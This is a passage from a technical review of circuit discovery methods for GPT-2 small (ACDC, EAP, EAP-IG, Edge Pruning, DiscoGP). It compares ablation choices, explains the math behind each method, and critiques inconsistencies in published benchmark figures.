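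Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole heads with averages at the word positions that the circuit does not use. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, the median rose to well over 100%. The isolated circuit did not match the model closely, because it favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

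Borrowed signals gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Replacing signals at every word position also lowered the score. Averaging over more prompts raised it, perhaps because an average over a handful of prompts still favours the names in them. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second. The middle half of the scores on single prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

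None of these IOI runs used zeros, so they can't settle the dispute between Yu and colleagues and their critics. To test zeros, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know what every part is for. One of these transformers reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges runs from the input to a head in the second layer and serves only to tell the head which position it is at. That information is the same for every string, so a signal borrowed from another string works just as well as the original, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zeros remove the position information, and the edge becomes essential. The edge plays the same role as c in the ReLU example, but in a working transformer.

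This difference had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on Tracr models, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. They had defined that circuit by zero ablation, but the methods searched with borrowed activations or approximations to them. When Miller and colleagues defined it by interchange ablation and changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, all three recovered it perfectly.

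Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For IOI, they recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next, and averages if it should include only the mechanism that chooses between the names.

The conclusion seems right, but their recommendation makes "averages" sound like a single option. An average over IOI prompts preserves whatever those prompts share, including the information that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text would mostly lose that information but keep the constant offsets that later components rely on, whereas zeros remove both. The choice of partner prompt matters in a similar way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the example of replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one. The circuit then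 has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

### The best possible constant

If every substitute does some harm of its own, one could choose the one that does the least. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. For a part A, they use the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M)

where M is the full model and L is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, for which they use KL divergence in their circuit experiments. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent, the standard way to train a network.

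The ReLU neuron shows how this differs from an average. This time we keep c and remove s, which is 0 and 2 equally often. The right outputs are 0 and 1. Replacing s with its average, 1, makes the sum zero and the output always 0, for a mean squared error of 0.5. Setting s to zero or drawing it at random from other prompts gives the same error. A constant of 1.5 cannot restore the lost information, but it halves the error to 0.25 by making the neuron output 0.5 every time, midway between the two right outputs.

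Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can have a lower average loss than the optimal one. A random substitute that is independent of the prompt has a loss equal to a weighted average of the losses of the constants it might take, and this average can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. They attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other substitutes do.

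On IOI, spoofing accounts for most of the damage from ablation. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation is 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of the loss with averages and 17.7% of the loss with randomly drawn activations. Roughly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation thus comes from substituting zero.

Whole circuits of 1,000 edges reached a KL divergence 62% lower with optimal constants than with averages, and 32% lower than with activations from near copies. Li and Janson left zeros out of that comparison. They also found that the hand-made IOI circuit compares much better with the best circuits under their method, optimal ablation. Under it, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made one, while under the other ablations even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. They take this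 as evidence for optimal ablation, arguing that the people who built the circuit by hand had studied the mechanism thoroughly. Yu and colleagues doubt the hand-made circuit itself, so this argument will not persuade them.

Optimal ablation also gives the circuit outside help. While searching for the circuit, Li and Janson fit a constant on the task for each component that loses an edge. The constants can't encode the answer to a particular prompt, but they can adjust the remaining parts to suit the task, much as retraining the model's biases would. A passing result therefore applies to the circuit together with its fitted constants.

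### Choosing an ablation

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one method. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues use interchange ablation, reasoning that components then take only values they would have on some input. They fix the partner of every prompt so that different groups run the same test. In the 2025 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues keep zeros, acknowledge that this has not been standard practice, and report that their search method also works with averages.

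Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present software in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that reports one score for borrowed activations alongside a separate one for zeros or averages. The software leaves negative scores as they are, because a negative score means that the isolated circuit did worse than the full model on a corrupted prompt. They cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, but Miller and colleagues mainly compared scores for the same circuit.

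Reporting more than one score makes sense, because each ablation puts a different question to the circuit.

| Substitute for everything outside the circuit | Question |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Can the circuit perform the task with no help at all, not even constants? |
| Averages over prompts for the task | Does the circuit supply everything that has to vary from one prompt to the next? |
| Signals from a near copy of the prompt | Does the circuit account for the difference that the changed word makes? |
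| Optimal constants | Is there any fixed setting of the other parts with which the circuit can do the task? |

If a circuit fails when the rest of the model is set to zero, running it again with averages helps show why. If it passes with averages, it probably lacks a constant, like the c in the ReLU example, or depends on the usual scale of the running total. If it fails again, it more likely lacks a part whose signal changes with the prompt.

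## How circuits are found, and which methods optimise for working alone

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with almost 10,000 digits. That is too many to test, so every search method takes shortcuts. Some methods measure or estimate how much each edge matters in the full model and keep the ones that matter most. Others train a mask, adjusting all its entries together until the remaining parts give the right output. Training can optimise directly for a circuit that works alone, but only if the experimenter sets the removed parts to zero during training. Several methods instead replace those parts with activations taken from runs of the full model.

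An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Two heads, A and B, each send a signal of 1 in favour of "Mary" on a normal prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. The model's score for "Mary" is the sum of the signals, capped at 1:

score = min(1, A + B)

Either head is enough by itself, much like the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

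Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Run the full model on the normal and corrupted prompts and store the signals.
2. Start at the output node. Replace the signal on one of its incoming edges with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much further the output moves from the full model's, usually in KL divergence.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
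4. After testing all the edges into a node, move to the node before it, and continue until reaching the input.

In the example, removing A changes nothing, because B still supplies a signal of 1. ACDC therefore drops A. Removing B would now lower the score to 0, so ACDC keeps B. The resulting circuit works, but if ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

ACDC tests each edge in a network that already lacks the edges it dropped earlier, which is why it keeps B. Bhaskar and colleagues' criticism that ACDC fails to capture how edges interact is therefore too strong. But ACDC never reconsiders a decision, and small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, ACDC would remove 500 edges that each raise the divergence by 0.0009, for a total rise of 0.45.

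ACDC is also slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. When Bhaskar and colleagues timed it on a single GPU, it took more than five hours with 200 IOI prompts and more than eleven with 400. The largest model they studied, CodeLlama-13B, has 3.9 million edges, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 small.

### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these tests with an estimate. It uses a loss L that falls as the model does better on the task, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. Each edge gets the score

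score = (z′ − z) · g

where z is the edge's signal on the normal prompt, z′ is its signal on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the input to the receiving component changes. Suppose that z is (2, 1), z′ is (0, 1) and g is (−0.5, 3). The score is then (−2 × −0.5) + (0 × 3) = 1, so swapping in the corrupted signal should raise the loss by about 1.

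Computing the formula for all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the same timings, EAP took 21 seconds with 200 prompts. The simplest way to build a circuit from the scores is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate it has on the normal prompt. This fails if the loss is flat there but not further away. Hanna and colleagues therefore adapted integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter, and called the result EAP-IG. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several steps and averages the gradients:

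score = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the gradient when the input is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. With m = 1, the formula is the same as EAP's. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP but is still very fast.

The capped score shows the effect of the averaging. The table compares the two-head model with a variant in which a single head sends a signal of 3, assuming that the signals grow in proportion to the blend.

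| | One head sending 3 | Two heads sending 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect of removing one head | 1 | 0 |
| EAP score | 0 | 0 for each |
| EAP-IG score with five steps | 0.6 | 0.4 for each |

EAP misses the single head completely, because the total is above the cap and a small change in the signal makes no difference. EAP-IG also evaluates blends where the total is below the cap. With two heads, it detects an effect that actually testing each head separately would miss, because the blend weakens both heads together.

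EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss, which EAP cannot. The unchanged model's divergence from itself is zero. This is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using blended prompts.

The averaged scores are still approximate. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects of swapping each edge, higher than EAP's on every task. But EAP-IG was worse than EAP at ranking the full list of edges, and its ranking agreed better with the measured effects only among roughly the top 50.

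### Why important edges may not form a working circuit

Even perfect estimates would not guarantee a working circuit, because each one measures the effect of removing a single edge while all the others stay in place. In the two-head example, removing either head alone has no measured effect, so a method that ranks heads by this effect would leave out both, and the circuit would score 0. Testing in sequence, as ACDC does, avoids this particular mistake.

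An edge is also useless if no route through the circuit connects it to both the input and the output. Hanna and colleagues selected EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges for subject–verb agreement, then repeatedly removed every component that had no incoming or no outgoing edges. This eliminated both circuits entirely. Of a 1,000-edge EAP circuit, 807 edges survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG.

Hanna and colleagues had already tried to prevent such gaps by building their circuits backwards from the output. At each step, they added the highest-scoring edge that led into a component already in the circuit. Every component therefore has a route to the output, but may not have one from the input. They suspect that finding the best fully connected circuit is computationally intractable.

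EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC can also miss edges that a circuit needs when run alone. If an edge carries the same signal on both prompts, z′ − z is zero, so EAP and EAP-IG give the edge a score of zero however large the gradient. ACDC also measures no effect, because it replaces the signal with an identical one. All three methods would therefore leave out an edge that supplies only a constant, like the position edge in Miller and colleagues' Tracr model.

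Yu and colleagues suggest that greedy methods with thresholds, which they say include ACDC and EAP, may be unsuitable for any kind of circuit discovery. Their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that these methods do not require the selected edges to perform the task without the other edges.

### Edge Pruning: training a mask with borrowed signals

Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, judges the whole circuit at once. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a trainable mask entry between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.3 mixes 30% of the real signal with 70% of the borrowed one. Training then minimises

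loss = KL(M ‖ C) + sparsity term

where M is the full model and C is the circuit with its borrowed signals. Since the divergence depends on all the mask entries together, training can discover that at least one of heads A and B has to stay.

The entries are random during training. For each one, the method draws a number u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = σ((ln(u / (1 − u)) + a) / β)

Here a is the number that training adjusts, β is a fixed temperature, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The method then stretches s to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The mask entry is therefore exactly 0 when s is below 0.083, exactly 1 when s is above 0.917, and a fraction in between.

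The sparsity term compares the share of edges removed so far, r, with a target, t:

sparsity term = λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

The target starts at zero and rises during training, so the circuit shrinks gradually. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, which keeps up the pressure to remove edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node and multiplied each edge's mask value by that of the node it comes from. Turning off a node then removes all its outgoing edges at once.

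At the end, they round the entries to 0 or 1, choosing the threshold so that the circuit's density matches the average of all the entries before rounding. Rounding can change how the circuit behaves. If A and B both had entries of 0.5, their signals would add up to 1 and the score would be perfect, but rounding both entries down would reduce it to 0. The random draws make such intermediate values less likely, because they push many entries all the way to 0 or 1.

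Training takes about 45 minutes for GPT-2 small, and dataset size hardly affects this because the number of training steps is fixed. With 100,000 prompts, training took 51 minutes, while EAP took more than three hours.

Edge Pruning tests the circuit as a whole, but in its usual form it does not train the circuit to work alone. The removed edges carry activations from another input throughout training, so the mask can rely on any constants in those activations. The method can use zeros instead, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for their Tracr models.

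### Weight pruning: thinning out every component

Weight pruning trains a mask over the individual weights inside the heads and MLPs. The idea predates circuit research. The lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019 helped encourage it by proposing that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that, when trained separately, can match the full network's performance after training. Later methods skipped the retraining and used masks to find subnetworks that already perform a task.

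Because the removed weights are zero during training, the remaining ones have to do the task without them. But all the edges remain, so a head that has lost most of its weights still receives signals from every earlier component and sends its output to every later one. The method removes a component only if it masks every weight inside it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report an IOI subnetwork with only 1.87% of the weights but 93.6% of the nodes. Such a mask gives little information about which components need to communicate.

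### DiscoGP: training on weights and edges together

Yu and colleagues designed DiscoGP (Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning) to find the sheaves described earlier. It trains one mask over the weights and another over the edges, and a zero in either mask sets the corresponding weight or edge to zero in the network. Setting every entry in the edge mask to one turns DiscoGP into ordinary weight pruning.

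Each mask entry has a trainable number l, called its logit, which is unrelated to the logits the model computes for words. At every training step, DiscoGP draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and calculates a score:

s = σ((l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the scores, called Gumbel-sigmoid scores, lie to 0 or 1. The table shows the calculation for two draws for an edge with l = 1 and τ = 1.

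| U₁ | U₂ | ln U₁ / ln U₂ | Logarithm of the ratio | l minus the logarithm | Score s | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 | −0.84 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 1: keep the edge |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10.32 | 2.33 | −1.33 | 0.21 | 0: cut the edge |

The same edge is in the circuit on one draw and out of it on the other, so training can compare the two. At any temperature, the chance of keeping an edge is σ(l), which is about 73% for l = 1. The random part of the formula has the same distribution as in Edge Pruning, but unlike Edge Pruning, DiscoGP never uses fractions of a signal. It keeps the edge if s is above 0.5 and cuts it otherwise.

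A hard cut-off causes a problem for gradient descent. A tiny change in l usually leaves the mask at exactly 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero and training gets no hint about which way to move. DiscoGP handles this with a straight-through estimator:

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s]detached + s

The term 1(s > 0.5) equals 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. "Detached" means the software treats the bracket as a constant when it calculates gradients. In the forward pass, the first draw gives m = (1 − 0.86) + 0.86 = 1, and the second gives m = (0 − 0.21) + 0.21 = 0. In the backward pass, only the final s contributes to the gradient, so the gradient with respect to l is s(1 − s)/τ, or about 0.12 for the first draw and 0.17 for the second. The network therefore runs with exact zeros and ones, while training uses the slope of the smooth score. This gradient is an approximation, but it indicates whether to raise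 or lower l.

Three losses determine the direction. The fidelity loss rewards the circuit for giving the same answer as the full model:

L_fidelity = −Σ ln p_m(ŷ | x)

The sum runs over the prompts x, ŷ is the full model's answer, and p_m is the probability that the masked network gives to that answer. A prompt adds 0.11 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. If a prompt adds less than ln 2, or 0.69, the circuit gives the answer more than half of the probability and therefore ranks it first. The loss is a smooth substitute for accuracy, which would be useless for training because it changes only when two answers swap places in the ranking. However, the loss rewards agreement with the full model even when the model's answer is wrong.

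The completeness loss applies to the complement. Reversing the mask, so that every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1, gives m̃, and the loss is

L_complete = −Σ Σ (1/K) ln p_m̃(yₖ | x)

The outer sum runs over the prompts and the inner one over the K possible answers. With two names, a complement that gives each a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 per prompt, the lowest possible value. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 1.20, whichever name gets the 90%. The target is therefore a complement with no preference between the names. This is sensible because a complement that always chose the wrong name would still contain information about the right one.

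In the two-head example, a circuit that contains only B answers correctly, but so does its complement, which contains A. The completeness loss therefore pushes A into the circuit. ACDC and Edge Pruning have nothing comparable, so both can stop once they have one of the two heads.

The sparsity loss pushes in the other direction:

L_sparse = average of σ(l) over all weights + average of σ(l) over all edges

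σ(l) is the probability of keeping an entry, so each average is the expected density of a random draw. Averaging separately also determines how heavily each kind of part is penalised. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its heads and MLPs, so keeping one edge is penalised about as much as keeping 2,600 weights.

Training minimises the weighted total

L = L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

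The experimenter chooses λ_c and λ_s. In the two-head example, these values determine whether the benefit of including A outweighs the penalty. DiscoGP may leave out a backup head if λ_s is large or λ_c is small, so what counts as "complete" always depends on these settings.

None of the losses measures whether the remaining parts are connected. After training, Yu and colleagues therefore delete every node that has lost all its weights, then every edge with no path to the output. In the 2024 version, they also deleted parts that cannot be reached from the input, reasoning that these no longer affect the answer. This is safe when missing signals are borrowed from the corrupted prompt, because a component with no real inputs just reproduces its output on that prompt. It is less safe when missing signals are set to zero, because GPT-2's components have biases, which are constants added whatever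 the input. A component with no inputs may therefore still send a constant that the circuit uses. Rerunning the test after the clean-up would show whether the deletion mattered.

### Later methods

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running EAP before Edge Pruning to combine the speed of the first with the accuracy of the second. In a hybrid attribution and pruning framework from 2025, EAP selects a smaller set of edges and Edge Pruning then trains a mask over them. This saves time, but the mask cannot recover an edge that EAP has discarded. In the two-head example, EAP gives both heads a score of zero, so a strict first step could remove both before training begins.

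*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) masks nodes instead of edges. The method trains masks for whole blocks, heads, MLPs and single neurons together, with a separate sparsity penalty for each size of part. If a mask removes an MLP, all the neurons inside it go too. The rest of the loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, with the removed parts taking their activations from a corrupted prompt. The method therefore finds smaller parts than Edge Pruning does but, like Edge Pruning, doesn't train them to work alone.

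Masking nodes instead of edges makes it practical to include individual neurons in the search. A single GPT-2 MLP has 2.3 million connections between its two layers, far too many to treat as edges in the computation graph. Node masks also send the same version of each component's output to all later components, so the model can keep its ordinary running total instead of a list of every earlier output. Haider and colleagues claimed that this reduced memory use by a factor of 5 to 10. The 2026 version, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, claims a factor of at least 3. However, a node mask cannot cut a head's connection to one MLP while leaving its connection to another.

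### Training on the test's own score

Of these methods, only weight pruning and DiscoGP use zeros as standard during the search.

| Method | What it selects | What it measures or minimises | In place of removed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | Change in the output when one more edge goes | Borrowed signals |
| EAP | Edges | Estimated effect of each edge on the task score | Borrowed signals |
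| EAP-IG | Edges | The same effect, or the effect on KL divergence, averaged along a path | Borrowed signals |
| Edge Pruning | Edges | KL divergence of the whole circuit, plus sparsity | Borrowed signals |
| Weight pruning | Weights | Error on the task, plus sparsity | Zeros |
| DiscoGP | Weights and edges | Disagreement with the model, preference left in the complement, and density | Zeros |
| Hybrid attribution and pruning | Edges | EAP's estimate, then Edge Pruning's loss | Borrowed signals |
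| Node pruning | Blocks, heads, MLPs and neurons | KL divergence of the whole circuit, plus sparsity | Borrowed signals |

DiscoGP's three losses are trainable versions of the three measures Yu and colleagues use to judge circuits: accuracy under zero ablation, accuracy of the complement, and density. ACDC and EAP never run a circuit under zero ablation during their search. When DiscoGP beats them on this test, some of its lead may come from optimising for the test's measures, and the result alone doesn't show how much comes from choosing better parts.

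How Yu and colleagues chose which circuits to report could add to this advantage. In the 2024 experiments, they saved several versions of each trained mask and reported the one with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. For ACDC, they picked the threshold that gave about the same edge density as DiscoGP. In 2025, they let ACDC and EAP keep more edges than DiscoGP, which favours the older methods. But extra edges help only if they include the ones that the circuit needs under zero ablation, and a search with borrowed signals does not select for them.

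Yu and colleagues' comparison with Edge Pruning is harder to interpret. They describe Bhaskar and colleagues' software as equivalent to DiscoGP without weight masks, although the published method uses borrowed signals and DiscoGP uses zeros. Their 2025 IOI result for Edge Pruning also has the same accuracy, KL divergence and edge density as their 2024 result for DiscoGP with edge masks only. The Edge Pruning figures may therefore come from a mask trained with zeros. If so, they measure how well edge masks perform when training matches the test, not how well circuits from the published method would perform.

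Training a circuit to work alone is reasonable if that is the goal. But it is a problem when comparing how well methods identify what the model already does, especially since training a mask might create an ability that the selected parts did not have. A fairer comparison would give every method the same substitute during the search. ACDC can replace each signal with zero instead of a signal from another input, and EAP can use zero for z′ in its formula. Any remaining gap would then better reflect differences between the search methods.

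## Which methods produce circuits that perform the task

In the 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, DiscoGP and weight pruning do well on every task, ACDC and EAP fail on IOI and factual recall, and Edge Pruning does well on some tasks but drops to chance on others. All of these runs set everything outside the circuit to zero. ACDC scored much better in later experiments that used a different number of edges or replacement values other than zero, so its failure here is only limited evidence against the method.

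### Five methods on GPT-2 small

Yu and colleagues ran each method five times on each task and say they report the averages. They used GPT-2 small because it is the only model that every method's original software supports. They set the thresholds for ACDC and EAP so that the circuits kept more edges than DiscoGP's. The table gives accuracy in percent, with edge density in brackets. Guessing scores 50% on every task except PARAREL, where it scores close to zero.

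| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning | Weight pruning | DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender ("herself", not "himself") | 83.3 (6.48) | 89.3 (4.88) | 88.4 (6.62) | 97.1 | 98.5 (3.88) |
| Pronoun number ("herself", not "themselves") | 81.0 (6.26) | 95.3 (8.66) | 87.9 (2.78) | 97.7 | 99.7 (1.94) |
| Noun ("this sketch") | 85.3 (7.35) | 85.7 (9.83) | 83.7 (2.27) | 95.3 | 95.3 (1.92) |
| Irregular noun ("those cacti") | 62.7 (6.61) | 60.0 (8.92) | 67.1 (2.46) | 94.3 | 95.8 (1.68) |
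| Noun after an adjective ("those good documentaries") | 82.4 (7.04) | 83.5 (9.90) | 50.3 (7.14) | 94.7 | 95.5 (5.71) |
| Irregular noun after an adjective ("this lost foot") | 50.2 (9.46) | 60.7 (6.89) | 56.3 (12.9) | 94.6 | 95.1 (6.22) |
| IOI | 51.6 (2.45) | 58.3 (3.48) | 100 (2.97) | 98.4 | 100 (2.03) |
| PARAREL facts, average of 12 relations | 1.0 (5.35) | 0.9 (5.92) | 90.4 (2.97) | 91.8 | 93.1 (2.91) |

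Weight pruning has no brackets because it keeps all the edges. It instead removes between 97% and 99.7% of the weights. DiscoGP removes a similar share of the weights and also most of the edges, without losing accuracy.

The three methods that train a mask produce circuits that perform IOI and PARAREL, but the two that score edges, ACDC and EAP, do not. On PARAREL, the ACDC and EAP circuits had about twice as many edges as DiscoGP's and still lost nearly all of the model's factual recall.

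The methods are less clearly separated on the grammar tasks. Over the six tasks, EAP averages 79.1%, ACDC 74.2% and Edge Pruning 72.3%. On pronoun number, EAP gets 95.3%, more than seven points above Edge Pruning. EAP beats Edge Pruning on five of the six tasks, with fewer edges on two of those, so training a mask doesn't guarantee a circuit that performs the task.

Some of these tasks also require a circuit to do much less than others. In "Raymond is selling this", the last word determines that the noun must be singular, so a circuit can answer without moving information between words. When an adjective follows, as in "those good", attention heads have to carry that information forward from "those". Edge Pruning falls from 83.7% to 50.3% when the adjective is added, even though its circuit has three times as many edges. ACDC and EAP lose little when the adjective is added, but both lose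 more than 20 points on irregular nouns. A single average over the grammar tasks would hide these different failures.

High accuracy is also easy to reach if the circuit keeps most of the model. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tested a coarser form of pruning that keeps or removes whole heads and MLPs. Its circuit scored 99.2% on IOI when the removed parts were set to zero, but it kept 84% of the nodes and 71% of the weights. Similar caution applies to weight pruning's high scores, because its circuits keep every edge.

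### Problems in the published figures

Several of the 2025 figures don't hold up well when compared with one another or with the 2024 version.

The clearest problem is in the mean-ablation results, where Yu and colleagues report that DiscoGP keeps its lead on IOI, with 100% accuracy against 51.6% for ACDC. But ACDC's accuracy and edge density match its zero-ablation results on IOI exactly, while its KL divergence of 0.120 and its complement score exactly match its zero-ablation results on another task, irregular nouns after an adjective. It looks as if someone assembled ACDC's row from those two by mistake.

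The row is also implausible by itself. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is 3.56, so on a typical prompt the right name gets about 97% of the two names' combined probability. A circuit that picks the wrong name gives the right one at most 50%, so on a typical prompt the KL divergence is at least 0.56 nats, counting only the two names. A circuit that is wrong 48.4% of the time should therefore have an average KL divergence of roughly 0.27 nats or more. This means the row can't support a claim about how ACDC performs with averages.

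Most of the main IOI results published in 2025 appear to be reused from 2024. For ACDC, weight pruning and DiscoGP, the accuracies, densities and KL divergences match those that Yu and colleagues published in 2024, apart from rounding. The 2025 row for Edge Pruning matches the 2024 row for DiscoGP with edge masks only, and only EAP's row is new. Two complement scores differ between the versions, but they appear to have been swapped. The 2024 figures come from the saved version of each circuit with the highest validation accuracy, whereas the 2025 figures are supposed to be averages of five runs. Five new runs would be very unlikely to reproduce the old numbers so closely. The IOI results are therefore better read as one selected result per method, with no information about how much the runs vary.

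This matters most for Edge Pruning. If its published software were equivalent to DiscoGP without weight masks, as Yu and colleagues say, the two should score about the same on the grammar tasks. They do not. Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP on edges only, with zeros, 20 times per task:

| Task | "Edge Pruning" in 2025 | DiscoGP on edges only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 88.4 (6.62) | 94.7 (2.42) |
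| Pronoun number | 87.9 (2.78) | 96.4 (2.21) |
| Noun | 83.7 (2.27) | 96.7 (1.51) |
| Irregular noun | 67.1 (2.46) | 98.7 (1.75) |
| Noun after an adjective | 50.3 (7.14) | 96.4 (2.16) |
| Irregular noun after an adjective | 56.3 (12.9) | 95.0 (2.59) |
| IOI | 100 (2.97) | 99.95 (3.04) |

The two columns agree only on IOI. One possible reason is that the 2025 column's IOI result comes from DiscoGP's own edge masks, while its grammar results come from Bhaskar and colleagues' software, which normally trains with borrowed signals. Poor settings for the grammar tasks could also explain the disagreement. Either way, the 50.3% result does not show that edge masks are inadequate, because edge masks trained with zeros reach 96.4% on that task with less than a third of the edges.

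In Chen and colleagues' results, edges-only DiscoGP averages 96.3% over the six grammar tasks, and the full method, which also prunes weights, averages 96.7%. Pruning weights makes the circuit much smaller but has little effect on whether it performs the task. The 20 runs per task also suggest that the method is reliable, but they aren't an independent check, because Xi Chen, Jingcheng Niu and Gerald Penn worked on both this study and DiscoGP.

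The main table's PARAREL averages of 90.4% for Edge Pruning, 91.8% for weight pruning and 93.1% for DiscoGP are accuracies on the prompts used to train the masks. An appendix gives scores on test prompts for each of the 12 relations, and these average 72.3%, 72.7% and 77.6% respectively. ACDC and EAP stay at about 1%, so the other three methods still perform far better, but the 93.1% figure overstates how accurate DiscoGP's circuits are on facts outside the training set.

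The drop from training to test accuracy varies widely between relations. DiscoGP's circuit for naming an entity's continent scores 92.6% in training and 95.6% on test prompts. Its circuit for naming the region that a city is the capital of falls from 94.6% to 57.7%. The second relation has only 234 prompts and many possible answers, while there are very few continents. Yu and colleagues expected some drop, because a model stores different facts in different places, and training doesn't push the mask to keep the weights for facts missing from the training prompts. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 version, where Yu and colleagues reported 98.5% for DiscoGP on PARAREL and described it as test accuracy.

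### ACDC with zeros during the search

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the same substitute in the search as in the final test. To test whether ACDC always finds the same circuit, they varied the order in which it examines the heads within each layer and averaged over the runs. They did this with both borrowed signals and zeros, at the same threshold of 0.00398.

With borrowed signals, ACDC kept 353 edges on average (1.09%) and scored 90.75%. With zeros, it kept 2,195 edges (6.76%) and scored 87.5%. The score with zeros is directly relevant to functional faithfulness, and it is far above the 51.6% in the 2025 comparison.

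The sixfold increase in edges makes sense because using zeros lets ACDC detect edges that supply only a constant. More generally, zeros raise the measured importance of many edges, so fewer fall below a fixed threshold.

DiscoGP still performs better. On the same task and with zeros throughout, Chen and colleagues' edges-only version averages 99.95% with 987 edges, fewer than half as many as ACDC kept. But the gap between the methods is about 12 percentage points, compared with 48 in the 2025 table. Greedy search with a threshold can evidently find a circuit that mostly works alone, at least on IOI, despite Yu and colleagues' doubts about such methods.

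The whole improvement can't simply be credited to the zeros either, because the new circuits also have nearly three times as many edges as the one that scored 51.6%. Separating the two effects would take two more runs, one using ACDC with zeros at 2.45% density and one testing with zeros a circuit of about 2,195 edges found with borrowed signals. No comparable rerun settles the question for EAP. Chen and colleagues found that EAP's circuits perform much worse than ACDC's at the same density. EAP's circuits did better than ACDC's on IOI in 2025, but they had 40% more edges.

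### High scores with borrowed signals

Almost every method does well on IOI if the final test also replaces missing signals with signals from other prompts instead of zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges by gradient descent. They ran each method 30 times, giving all four the same 100 prompts in each run, and extracted circuits of exactly the same size as the published IOI circuit. They then measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts, with signals from three other prompts in place of the missing ones.

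| Task | Circuit size | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Later year | 235 edges | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation | 24 edges | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms | 8 heads | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

(The later-year row counts any year after the starting year as correct. The other rows count agreement with the model, including its mistakes, which are rare on IOI.)

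In GPT-2's graph of 32,491 edges, 963 edges would be about 3%, close to the densities in the 2025 comparison. So when the other parts still send signals, ACDC and EAP can find circuits of roughly this size that answer correctly more than 90% of the time. The extra edges in Chen and colleagues' zero-ablation runs can't explain this.

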